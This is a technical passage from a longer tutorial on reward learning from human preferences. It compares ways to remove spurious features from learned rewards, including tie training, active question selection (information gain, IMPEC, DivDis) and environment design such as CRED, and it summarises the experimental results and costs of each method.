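Per training example, a tie corrects the scores at most half as strongly as a strict preference. But a strict preference keeps pushing the scores after they are equal, so it can overshoot, while a tie stops there. Strict pairs also require someone to name the feature and find or write answers that have less of it. Ties can correct features that nobody has listed, if the answers happen to differ in them. For a large, known bias, a developer could start with strict pairs and switch to ties as the gap closes, though neither study tested this combination.

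### Treating a tie as a third outcome

Balanced labels force every tie into a format with a winner and a loser. One can instead let the model predict three outcomes. In an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that Roger Davidson published in 1970, the probability of a tie is

P(tie) = ν / (exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2) + ν),

where m is the score gap and ν sets how common ties are. If ν = 2, people call half of all exactly equal pairs a tie.

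The loss on a tie again has its minimum at a gap of zero, but the push toward zero is weaker. At a gap of 1 point and ν = 2, it is 0.12, compared with 0.23 for balanced labels. The two pushes become equal as ν approaches zero. A weaker push makes sense when raters also use "equal" for small differences, because their label is only approximate evidence of equality. Davidson's model is therefore suited to ties that raters report, and balanced labels to pairs constructed to be equal. Balanced labels also work with existing DPO or reward-model software, since they leave the loss function unchanged.

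Lu and colleagues used a squared penalty when they retrained RRM. The push from this penalty keeps growing with the gap, while the push from balanced labels can't exceed 0.5. A false tie between a good answer and a bad one could therefore do much more damage under the squared penalty.

### Costs

| Cost | Tie training | Selective Tie Learning |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | 30% ties in the hotel task, 8,000 ties among 32,000 pairs for the neural network | 500 ties in the main language-model comparison, chosen from a larger pool |
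| New human labels | None, because formulas defined quality | None, because the edits kept quality the same |
| Model calls | None to write the ties | None to write the ties, but one model scores the whole pool |
| Extra training | Only the added pairs | The added pairs, plus a complete first training run on strict preferences |

These controlled experiments used no human labels, but on natural data people would have to confirm that the responses are equally good. At the $1.00 per judgement that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid, three judgements on each of 500 ties would cost $1,500. Ranking the pool first would avoid paying for ties that have no effect, and people would then catch the false ties that the ranking tends to select. Rewriting answers with a language model would add about one call per tie.

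Ties can separate features that always or nearly always coincide. They can also counter biased labels if the judgement of equality doesn't share the bias. When a causal feature is missing from the input, ties reduce the weight on its proxy but can't supply the missing information, so accuracy on ordinary comparisons may fall.

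## Choosing the comparison that best separates two explanations

The labels on edited pairs and ties usually follow from how someone made the pairs, so they depend on the developer's view of what people want. A developer who doesn't know whether a person cares about the size of a box or its colour has to ask. The question only helps if the two explanations predict different answers, which makes it a disambiguating query. An algorithm can look for such questions in a pool of existing recordings or responses by repeating four steps:

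1. Keep several candidate rewards that fit the comparisons so far, each with a probability of being the true one.
2. For every question in the pool, predict the person's answer under each candidate.
3. Ask the question on which these predictions differ most.
4. Multiply each candidate's probability by the probability it gave to the actual answer, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

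Methods differ mainly in how they measure disagreement in step 3. *Selective Tie Learning* also searches a pool, ranking ties by their score gap, but it doesn't require anyone to answer a question.

### Volume removal

An early measure for robot rewards comes from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They constructed their questions instead of drawing them from a pool, but the measure works for both. Let P(q | Q, ω) be the probability that a person whose true reward is ω gives answer q to question Q. In the form that Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, restate, the algorithm picks the question Q that maximizes

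min over q of E[1 − P(q | Q, ω)],

where E is the average over the candidates. Before rescaling, an answer shrinks the probability of every candidate that did not fully expect it. The total loss is the volume removed, and the minimum guards against the less informative answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, average over the answers instead, which gives

volume removed = 1 − Σ P(q)²,

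where P(q) is the candidates' average prediction for answer q. With two options, both versions are highest when the average prediction is 50%.

Unfortunately, the average prediction is also 50% when the two options are identical. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options always maximizes volume removal, although its answer gives no information about the reward. They argue that the method had worked in practice only because the search for the maximum tended to get stuck on more useful questions. Even then, the options can be too similar for a person to compare. If a robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal might lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

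### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward:

gain = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | Q, ω)].

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even given the true reward, because people sometimes answer inconsistently. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard for the algorithm to predict but easy for the person to give.

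Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally likely. One rewards a robot arm for picking up the larger box and the other for picking up the red one. The person gives the answer that matches her true reward 90% of the time.

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Large blue box or small red box | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| Large red box or small blue box | 0.18 | 0 |
| Two identical recordings | 0.50 | 0 |

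For the question in the top row, both answers are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. If the true reward were known, the answer would still be a 90:10 choice, so the second term is 0.47 bits and the difference is 0.53 bits. In the middle row, both candidates predict the same answer with 90% probability, so the two terms are equal and their difference is zero.

The gain also depends on how clear the choice is to the person. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 90% accuracy corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points. If the better option under each candidate leads by only half a point, the person answers correctly 62% of the time, and the gain is 0.04 bits.

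In simulations with 100 random rewards per task, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four tasks, which included driving a car and reaching with a robot arm. They also asked 15 people about two of the simulated tasks and 12 people about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. Participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as significantly easier, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which combines comparisons with demonstrations, reports the same advantage over volume removal.

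These rewards were weighted sums of a few known features. With so few unknowns, the candidates can cover most of the plausible rewards. A neural network can fit the same comparisons in far more ways.

### How many questions are necessary

Each answer for one candidate multiplies its odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Only the difference between the two candidates' answer counts matters.

| Lead in answers | Probability of the leading candidate | Gain from another separating question |
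|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 90% | 0.21 bits |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.03 bits |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.003 bits |

Passing 99% therefore takes a lead of three. Because the person sometimes answers wrongly, reaching that lead takes about 3.7 questions on average. If only 5% of the comparisons in the pool separate the candidates, random selection needs about 75 comparisons (3.7 / 0.05). If two features have a correlation of 0.99 and disagree in 1 comparison out of 200, random selection needs about 750.

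Information gain can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question, measured in the same units, from its information gain, and stop when the result is not positive for any question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the algorithm in this example would stop at a lead of two, just short of 99% confidence.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Asking one person the same question three times does not give three independent answers, so the questions should differ in everything except which candidate they favour.

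Asking one question at a time is also slow, because the algorithm has to update the candidates and search the pool after every answer. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore select ten questions at once from a pool of 500,000. The ten questions that score highest individually tend to be near-duplicates, so one of their methods starts with the top 200 and repeatedly drops the less informative of the two most similar questions until ten remain. Asking in batches takes more questions in total but less waiting, and several people can answer a batch in parallel.

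### IMPEC: ranking recordings instead of comparing isolated pairs

Chen and colleagues applied information gain to the problem of spurious features. Their method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), sorts recordings from best to worst so that each answer produces more than one label. The steps are as follows:

1. Train a Bayesian neural network on an initial set of random comparisons. Instead of a single value for each weight, this network has a normal distribution over possible values. Drawing ten sets of weights gives ten candidate rewards.
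2. Keep a chain of recordings already in order. Recordings that the person considers equally good share a place in the chain.
3. For each recording outside the chain, use the candidates to predict where it belongs. Select the recording whose true place would provide the most information about the network's weights.
4. Insert this recording by asking the person to compare it with a few recordings in the chain. The network's estimate, plus or minus one standard deviation across the candidates, suggests where to start.
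5. Derive the remaining labels. The new recording loses to everything above it in the chain and beats everything below.
6. Retrain the network on all the labels and repeat until the question budget runs out.

With 15 recordings in the chain, for example, repeatedly halving the range finds the right place in four questions. These answers produce 15 labels because preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). Using the network's estimate can reduce the number of questions further.

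A wrong answer affects other labels in the same way. Suppose the new recording is better than all 15, but the person wrongly says it is worse than the middle one. Even if her other answers are correct, the recording ends up in ninth place, and eight of its 15 labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their simulated answers low and list sensitivity to noise as a limitation. Real people judging similar answers from a chatbot would make many more mistakes.

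### Results on Confusing Minigrid

Chen and colleagues tested IMPEC on Confusing Minigrid, the set of six grid worlds mentioned earlier. In three of them (Empty, Dynamic Obstacles and Lava), an agent has to reach a goal cell while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, calm water predicts success. But a reward for calm water also goes to an agent that stands still anywhere. In the other three worlds, the misleading cue is the usual position of the goal or door, or the usual colour of the key, and it no longer holds during the test.

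All methods had the same budget of 300 answers on four tasks and 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door. IMPEC used half or two thirds of it for the initial random comparisons and the rest for sorting. The table shows the average return under the true reward over five runs with different random seeds. The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least as large as IMPEC's if IMPEC were no better than the baseline, which uses random comparisons.

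| Task | Baseline | Volume removal | Pairwise information gain | IMPEC | p-value for IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 14.66 | 7.33 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 4.06 | 5.34 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 9.75 | 13.33 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 4.66 | 3.60 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 10.80 | 9.93 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

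IMPEC had the highest average on five tasks, and every method did badly on Go to Door. The statistical evidence is weak because only one of the six p-values is below the usual 0.05 threshold, and that one would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six tasks.

The averages mostly reflect how often a run failed completely because the learned reward favoured the spurious goal. On Lava, the standard deviation between runs was 12.8 for the baseline and 2.0 for IMPEC. With five runs, one more or one fewer failure changes the average considerably.

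Chen and colleagues also gave the baseline more data. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, and its results matched IMPEC's consistency only with 1,500. They describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but that counts only IMPEC's 150 initial comparisons. IMPEC used 300 answers in total, so the baseline needed about five times as many human labels.

### Why information gain alone often did no better

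Pairwise information gain, the method from Bıyık and colleagues, did not differ significantly from the baseline on any task, and its average was lower on four. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, Chen and colleagues removed parts of IMPEC and counted the failures.

| Method | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| IMPEC | 2 |
| IMPEC without derived labels | 3 |
| IMPEC with recordings chosen at random | 4 |
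| Pairwise information gain, without ranking | 6 |
| Baseline | 6 |

The differences are small, but they suggest that ranking contributes at least as much to the improvement as choosing recordings well. Ranking may help because it produces more labels and connects them better. On Lava-Position, IMPEC and the baseline each used 600 answers, but IMPEC's final dataset had 791 distinct labelled pairs among 405 recordings, while the baseline's had 594 among 538.

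Another likely reason is that information gain treats all uncertainty about the reward the same. Suppose nine of the ten candidates reward calm water and one rewards reaching the goal. A question that separates these two explanations gains 0.21 bits, as in the table for a candidate at 90%. If the candidates are evenly split on an unimportant detail, such as how much a detour matters, a question about that detail gains 0.53 bits, so the algorithm asks it instead. The algorithm would eventually return to the question about the two explanations, but the budget may run out first.

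### Two ways to miss the error

If all ten candidates reward calm water, they all predict the same answer to a comparison between an agent standing at the goal and one standing elsewhere. The comparison then appears to have no information gain, even though it is in the pool. This can easily happen with neural networks, because networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same easy feature. Sampling weights around a single trained network makes it even more likely.

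The candidate reward functions can also all lack a feature that matters to people. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked 15 people 100 actively chosen questions each about simulated driving. The initial candidates all used the same four hand-written features: staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The researchers then used the answers to train a neural network that added a fifth feature. It improved predictions on 75 new comparisons for 14 of the 15 people, by between 2% and 21%. Better questions about the original four features could not have achieved this, because no weighting of them described what these people wanted.

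The method also fails when the candidates differ but no question in the pool separates them, for example when every large box in the recordings is red. Someone then has to create new situations and ask about them. The feeding robot nearly had this problem, because few of its recordings showed the spoon behind the patient's head.

In both cases the information gain is close to zero, just as it is when the algorithm has found the right answer, so the stopping rule ends the questions while the reward is still wrong. A developer can partly tell these cases apart by checking the candidates' probabilities. If several very different candidates remain likely but no question has any gain, the pool lacks a question that separates them. If all the candidates agree, the probabilities don't help, and the developer needs candidates that were trained to differ.

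### Training candidates to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a way to find such candidates for image and text classifiers. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or heads. Each head has to predict the training labels correctly, but the heads have to make different predictions on a second, unlabelled set of examples. This second set must include examples in which features that occur together in the training data occur separately. For instance, if all the cows in the training photos stand on grass and all the camels on sand, the unlabelled photos should include some cows on sand.

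The training loss is

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ).

L is the ordinary error on the labelled data. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's predictions reveal about the other's. R keeps a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

Penalizing mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled photos pushes the heads towards independent predictions, which usually means relying on different features. Rewarding opposite answers would not work, because one head could reverse another's answer on every photo and still use the same feature. Their mutual information would be high, though, because knowing one head's answer would reveal the other's.

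After training, the algorithm finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels them. The algorithm then selects the head with the highest accuracy on these examples.

The researchers tested this on photos of water birds and land birds. In the training data, every water bird had water behind it and every land bird had land. They measured each method's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

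| Method, with two candidates | Accuracy on the hardest combination |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| Two networks trained separately, then labels to choose one | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row shows the failure that occurs when the candidates share errors. Labeling the most disputed photos hardly helped, because neither network had learned to recognize the birds reliably. Training the candidates to differ made the labels useful. DivDis, which trains them this way, used only 16 labels by default. On this task and a similar one with faces, it did better with four extra labels than two network-retraining methods did with 128.

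On the original face dataset, where the spurious correlation was strong but not perfect, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the hardest group, compared with 81.1% for a method that gives more weight to misclassified examples. That method needed group labels to tune its settings, and its accuracy fell to 40.6% without them.

Lee and colleagues did not test DivDis on preferences. A developer could adapt it by giving a reward model several heads, fitting all of them to the existing comparisons and penalizing mutual information between their predicted choices on unlabelled pairs. For language models, the unlabelled pairs could be responses that differ in length or flattery. The heads might all miss the right feature, particularly if there are only two heads and many spurious features. But the developer could at least see what the heads disagree about before paying for more labels.

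### Collecting comparisons on the latest behaviour

A common alternative is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's behavior, without using candidate rewards. This seems promising because once the robot has moved the spoon behind the patient's head, people can say that they don't like it.

Tien and colleagues tried this in an appendix. They trained a reward and a policy on the original recordings, then ran 50 cycles of further training. In each cycle, they recorded ten runs of the latest policy and labelled every pair of new runs and every pairing of a new run with an original recording. They added these labels to the training data and briefly continued training both the reward and the policy. Even with their smallest dataset of 40 recordings, each cycle would add at least 445 comparisons, for a total of more than 22,000. At the end, the reward's test error was still very low and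 the policy still performed badly.

This is surprising, because the new comparisons should include some that contradict the error. The reward may have been trained too little in each cycle to correct the error, or the policy may have found a new error whenever the old one shrank. Ten runs of the same policy also tend to be similar, so many of the new comparisons are redundant.

The experiment was preliminary and did not test information gain, because the comparisons were not chosen by how well they separated rival rewards. It does show that adding comparisons on the policy's own mistakes is not always enough, even when every label is correct.

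### Active selection for language models

Most work on choosing comparisons for language models aims to reduce the number of labels needed rather than to remove spurious features. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a strategy for this in online DPO, in which the language model keeps generating new answers during training and a judge labels them. The strategy selected prompts by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, then filtered pairs of answers by their difference in reward. It offered little or no benefit over random selection. The paper suggests this is because the model already generates a varied pool of answers and starts with good knowledge from its earlier training. The experiments covered only this strategy and models with up to seven billion parameters.

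The result doesn't rule out selecting questions as a remedy for spurious features. A single model can be very uncertain about a prompt on which all plausible rewards agree. Average performance can also stay the same while a rare but important error disappears. A fairer test would compare randomly selected questions with questions chosen to separate two named explanations, and measure accuracy on data where the spurious correlation is reversed.

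Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, come closer to the problem of spurious features. They use many cheap labels from a language model and a smaller number of trusted human ones. A human prefers the first answer with probability σ(X·θ), where X contains the feature differences between the answers and θ the human weights. The judge prefers it with probability σ(X·θ + W·a), where W contains features that may bias the judge and a the strength of each bias. For a given selection of comparisons, the information about the human weights is

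A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

A is the information the labels would provide if the judge had no bias. D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap.

When people value one feature, another biases the judge, and all labels are equally uncertain, the judge's comparisons provide A(1 − ρ²) of information, where A is the apparent information and ρ is the correlation between the two features. At a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the apparent information remains. The factor 1 − ρ² is the reciprocal of the variance inflation factor. Because correlation between the features reduces the information, the method favours comparisons in which they disagree. It also gives more weight to reward errors that would change the policy's behaviour.

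Du and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges and 15 budgets. They measured the regret of a proxy policy based on the learned reward, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy. Average regret was 29.1% lower than with an otherwise identical selection method that ignored the judge's bias. However, the method has to learn the possible biases from earlier comparisons labelled by both people and the judge, and errors at this stage can make it do worse than the method that ignores bias. It also takes the human labels as the target, so it cannot correct a bias toward flattery that people share with the judge.

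Their analysis also shows that biases that cancel out in a random sample may no longer cancel out when comparisons are selected by disagreement. Consider a judge who is right 93% of the time on ordinary comparisons but only 40% of the time when the better answer is shorter. If such comparisons make up 5% of the pool, the judge's overall accuracy is 90%. But these are the comparisons that separate a reward for quality from a reward for length. On them, an algorithm that assumes 90% accuracy and stops when one explanation leads by three judgments would choose the reward for length 77% of the time, with a stated confidence of over 99%.

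### Costs

| Cost | IMPEC | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | None written, 300 or 600 selected from existing recordings, plus derived labels | None written, but an unlabelled set in which the features come apart |
| New human labels | 300 or 600 answers per task, simulated in the experiments | 16 by default |
| Model calls | None to a language model, but ten candidate rewards score the pool | None to a language model, but every head scores the unlabelled set |
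| Extra training | A Bayesian network that keeps training while the answers come in | About twice the computation per training step |

The methods can't be compared fairly by the difference in human labels, because DivDis starts from a labelled dataset, while IMPEC's budget includes its initial comparisons. Given a labelled dataset and two good candidates, a few answers may be enough to choose between the candidates. Most of the effort is then in finding candidates that differ in the right way.

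Choosing questions works best when the two features nearly always coincide, because random selection would rarely find the few comparisons that separate them. It cannot help if the pool contains no such comparisons. Biased answers do more harm here than in random sampling, so the people who answer should be more careful than those who labelled the original data, or at least not share their bias. If the input omits the causal feature, no candidate can use it, whichever questions are chosen.

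## Creating new situations in which the explanations disagree

When no existing comparison separates the explanations, a new scene is needed that does, such as one with a large blue box and a small red one. A developer can build this scene by hand if there are only two named explanations, and an algorithm can search for it if there are many possible rewards and the environment is complicated.

### A goal that is always yellow and always on the right

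Suppose a robot has to fetch a ball. In every training scene, a yellow ball lies at the right-hand end of the room and a blue cube at the left-hand end, and a person prefers recordings in which the robot goes to the ball. Rewards for reaching balls, reaching yellow things and reaching the right-hand end all explain her choices equally well. The table shows which way the robot should go under each reward, and therefore which recording the person should prefer.

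| Object on the left | Object on the right | Reward for balls | Reward for yellow | Reward for the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | Yellow ball | Right | Right | Right |
| Yellow ball | Blue cube | Left | Left | Right |
| Yellow cube | Blue ball | Right | Left | Right |
| Blue ball | Yellow cube | Left | Right | Right |

The top row is the training scene, where all three rewards agree, so an answer about it gives no information. In each of the other rows, one reward disagrees with the other two. If the three rewards are equally likely and the person answers correctly 90% of the time, asking about any one of these other scenes gives, on average, 0.48 bits of information about which reward is correct.

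Two scenes are enough if she makes no mistakes. Suppose the developer asks about the yellow ball on the left and then about the yellow cube on the left. If she answers "left, right", she wants balls. If she answers "left, left", she wants yellow things, and if she answers "right, right", she wants the right-hand end. None of the rewards predicts "right, left", so that answer means she made a mistake or the true reward is not on the list.

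A scene with three objects can separate all the rewards at once. With a yellow cube on the left, a blue ball in the middle and a green cube on the right, each reward predicts a different choice. At 90% accuracy, with errors split evenly, the information gain is 1.02 bits.

She may instead want only yellow balls. A yellow cube and a blue ball would then both disappoint her, and the developer would learn little from her choice between them. To test for this, the developer can put a blue ball in an otherwise empty room and ask her to compare a robot that fetches it with one that stands still.

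Trained agents can confuse such features. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. These agents learned from the true reward rather than from comparisons, so the experiments show errors in a policy, not in a learned reward, but the training data is ambiguous in the same way.

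Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. In a different maze, where the goal was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large area. The number of new scenes needed to fix the error therefore varies a lot.

A label such as "colour" can also cover several explanations. Screens make yellow from red and green light, so an agent that responds only to red light will treat red and yellow objects alike. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes tests for this. After training an agent on a white line, the researchers gave it a choice between a white gem and a line that was red, yellow or white. These line colours match white in one, two and three colour channels respectively.

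### Earlier methods: questions for a reward designer

The idea of searching for revealing situations developed partly in work on rewards that people write by hand. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer tests a robot in places without lava, and the robot later drives through lava. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour in the tests. The method therefore treats a hand-written reward w as evidence about the training environment only. If r* is the true reward, the designer chooses w with probability

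P(w | r*) ∝ exp(β × the r* score of the behaviour that w produces in training),

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward, and the weight on lava stays uncertain.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added questions to inverse reward design. In its example, Alice designs a reward for an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight on the list, a $7 nonstop one. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one.

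The algorithm then offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but by choosing the $8 one she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. The list of flights hasn't changed, but the question includes behaviour that a well-tuned assistant would never have shown her.

In another type of question, the designer sets one, two or three weights and the algorithm fixes the rest. In simulations with 20 features, after as few as five questions, even having the designer choose from small random sets of rewards gave better behaviour in new environments than repeatedly having them choose from all rewards. Actively chosen questions did better still. But when the true reward contained interactions between features and the algorithm assumed a plain weighted sum, it became confident in a reward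 that performed badly in new environments.

These questions can't reveal anything about a feature that is absent from the training environment. If the list has no overnight flights, no reward can lead the assistant to buy one. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments to fix this. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) does so for a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane.

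In one method, the designer chooses weights for six features, such as the distance to other cars. The algorithm keeps 500 candidate rewards, generates 64 random arrangements of two cars and two traffic cones, and proposes the arrangement with the highest information gain. The designer watches how the car behaves there and revises the reward. Each revision is a complete reward function, which contains more information than a comparison but takes an expert to write.

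With simulated designers, choosing arrangements by information gain worked better than proposing random arrangements or the most crowded ones. One proposed road was nearly empty, yet the current reward made the car crash. He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who did four rounds of design with each method. The rewards they wrote using information gain led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the road.

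The criteria would have been a poor guide for finding new situations. In some of the proposed scenes that the experts rated worst, the car violated none of the criteria but narrowly missed another vehicle.

### How CRED builds a question

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), short for Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design, also searches over environments, but the person only has to compare two recordings. An earlier version appeared in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025).

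CRED assumes that the reward of a recording is a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of a route and the distance it covers on grass. It starts with all weight vectors up to a fixed length equally likely. To choose a question, it takes these steps:

1. Propose an environment, for example a street map with different surfaces.
2. Draw a number of weight vectors from the current belief, and keep those that point in the most different directions.
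3. For each of these, find the behaviour that earns the highest reward in the proposed environment, by training a policy or planning a path.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of the resulting recordings, and keep the best pair.
5. Propose another environment and repeat steps 2 to 4. When the search ends, show the person the best pair from any environment.

The person's answer then updates the belief through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the search starts again.

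Suppose a delivery robot can take a 100-metre route that includes 20 metres of grass or a 150-metre paved route. One candidate reward subtracts a point for every metre travelled. Another also subtracts an extra point for every metre of grass. The short route loses 100 points under the first reward and 120 under the second, and the paved route loses 150 under both. Both rewards favour the short route, so a person's choice between the routes can't distinguish them. If the algorithm turns another 60 metres of the short route into grass, that route loses 180 points under the second reward. The second reward now favours the paved route while the first still favours the short one, so the person's choice can distinguish them.

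Step 3 also helps by showing what each candidate reward would lead to if a robot optimized it. If one of CRED's candidates gave a small weight to joint speed, as the learned reward in Reacher did, the person could see the arm spin before anyone deployed the reward.

For step 5, CRED uses Bayesian optimization, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation. From the environments tried so far, it estimates an untried environment's information gain μ and the uncertainty σ in that estimate. It then tries the environment with the highest μ + κσ, where κ sets how much the search favours unfamiliar environments. Bayesian optimization works best when the environment has few adjustable parameters. The layout of seven kinds of object on a 4 × 4 grid has 112 yes-or-no entries, so Tung and colleagues trained a neural network to compress it into 20 numbers.

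### Results with simulated users

Tung and colleagues tested CRED on three tasks, each with ten simulated users who had different true rewards. The right-hand column shows the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values.

| Task | What the search can change | Final accuracy of CRED |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | Wind power | 0.998 |
| Carrying coffee over a cluttered table | Positions of the objects | 0.979 |
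| Delivering food through streets | Surfaces along the shortest route | 0.906 |

CRED's accuracy passed 0.95 within four questions on the landing task and within ten on the table task. On the street task, its accuracy apparently leveled off after about 16 questions, at a lower final value.

These correlations allow larger weights on spurious features than one might expect. Features vary independently on a grid, so if a learned reward has the correct weight on one feature and a spurious weight s times as large on another, with both features scaled to the same spread, its correlation with the true reward is 1/√(1 + s²). A correlation of 0.979 is therefore compatible with a spurious weight a fifth as large as the correct one, and 0.906 with one almost half as large.

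One baseline chose questions by information gain from recordings of random movements, as Bıyık and colleagues had done. The other trained a policy on the average reward under the current belief and made it act randomly a quarter of the time. CRED was the most accurate method on all three tasks. The second baseline levelled off at about 0.6, and its questions stopped being informative after about the eighth.

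To test whether the search over environments matters, Tung and colleagues replaced the environments it found with the same number of random ones. The results were worse in every case except random movements on the street task, where they were competitive. This may be because those recordings didn't have to reach the destination and so covered more combinations of features.

The 2025 version measured behaviour directly, which is a more convincing test. The researchers trained policies on the learned rewards and calculated how far those policies fell short of the best possible result in new environments.

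| Method | Shortfall on terrain grids | Shortfall on street maps |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |
| CRED without the search over environments | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Average-reward policy | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Average-reward policy with the search | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Random movements, chosen by information gain | 4.43% | 0.33% |

Neither part of CRED beat random movements on its own. On the terrain grids, searching over environments also helped the average-reward policy, but it helped much more when the recordings came from rewards that disagreed. CRED's lead was statistically significant on the terrain grids but not on the street maps. CRED reached the true reward within 15 questions, while the next best method took about 25.

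### Results with people

For the 2026 version, Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people on a university campus. Each person answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The table shows medians, and lower is better for mental workload.

| Measure | CRED | Random movements in random environments | Average-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, street task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
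| Mental workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's lead was significant on every measure except accuracy on the table task, where its lead over random movements was not. The researchers noticed a few outliers on that task and suspect that some participants didn't follow the instructions.

Those instructions limit what the study can show. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so that they would have a true reward to compare with. The study therefore measures how well six answers convey a preference that somebody has already put into words, but developers need disambiguating queries most when nobody has done so. On the street task, the true reward made asphalt 2.5 times as bad as grass. Participants heard only that the robot should avoid asphalt and that grass might take more energy,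 so part of the error may come from the instructions.

The study also didn't include recordings from disagreeing rewards in random environments. It shows that people find CRED's questions easier than random ones, but not whether the search over environments contributed to this.

### Counterfactual demonstrations

A person can also say directly whether a feature matters, if someone first finds the right feature to ask about. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, start from a robot that has failed. In their example, a household robot crashes when its owner tells it to get her mug. The mug is glass, and the robot had trained only with ceramic and metal ones. The method works as follows:

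1. The owner demonstrates the correct behaviour once in the same scene.
2. An algorithm edits visual features of the scene, such as the mug's material or colour, and runs the robot's policy on each version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot act as in the demonstration.
3. The owner sees the failure beside the successful run in the edited scene, and says whether the edited feature should matter for the task.
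4. If it shouldn't, the algorithm copies her demonstration with every other value of that feature, and the robot trains on the copies.

The edits resemble single-feature edits to text, but the person judges the feature instead of comparing the two versions, so one answer can replace many comparisons. The answer may differ between owners. For example, someone who thinks of the glass object as a cup doesn't want the robot to fetch it when asked for a mug.

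People need to see the edited scene to judge which features matter. In a pilot study, Peng and colleagues asked five people to list the features that matter for a task, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many, and three listed too few because they couldn't imagine how the scene might change. For example, when the robot had to put something on a blue pan, they mentioned the colour but not the shape, since the goal in front of them happened to be a pan.

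In the main study, 20 people each worked on 12 tasks, for 240 responses. The tasks involved moving to a coloured goal, unlocking a door with a key, and placing objects with a simulated robot arm. Participants identified the feature behind the failure significantly more often after seeing the counterfactual demonstration. The improvement was largest in the robot arm tasks, where objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours.

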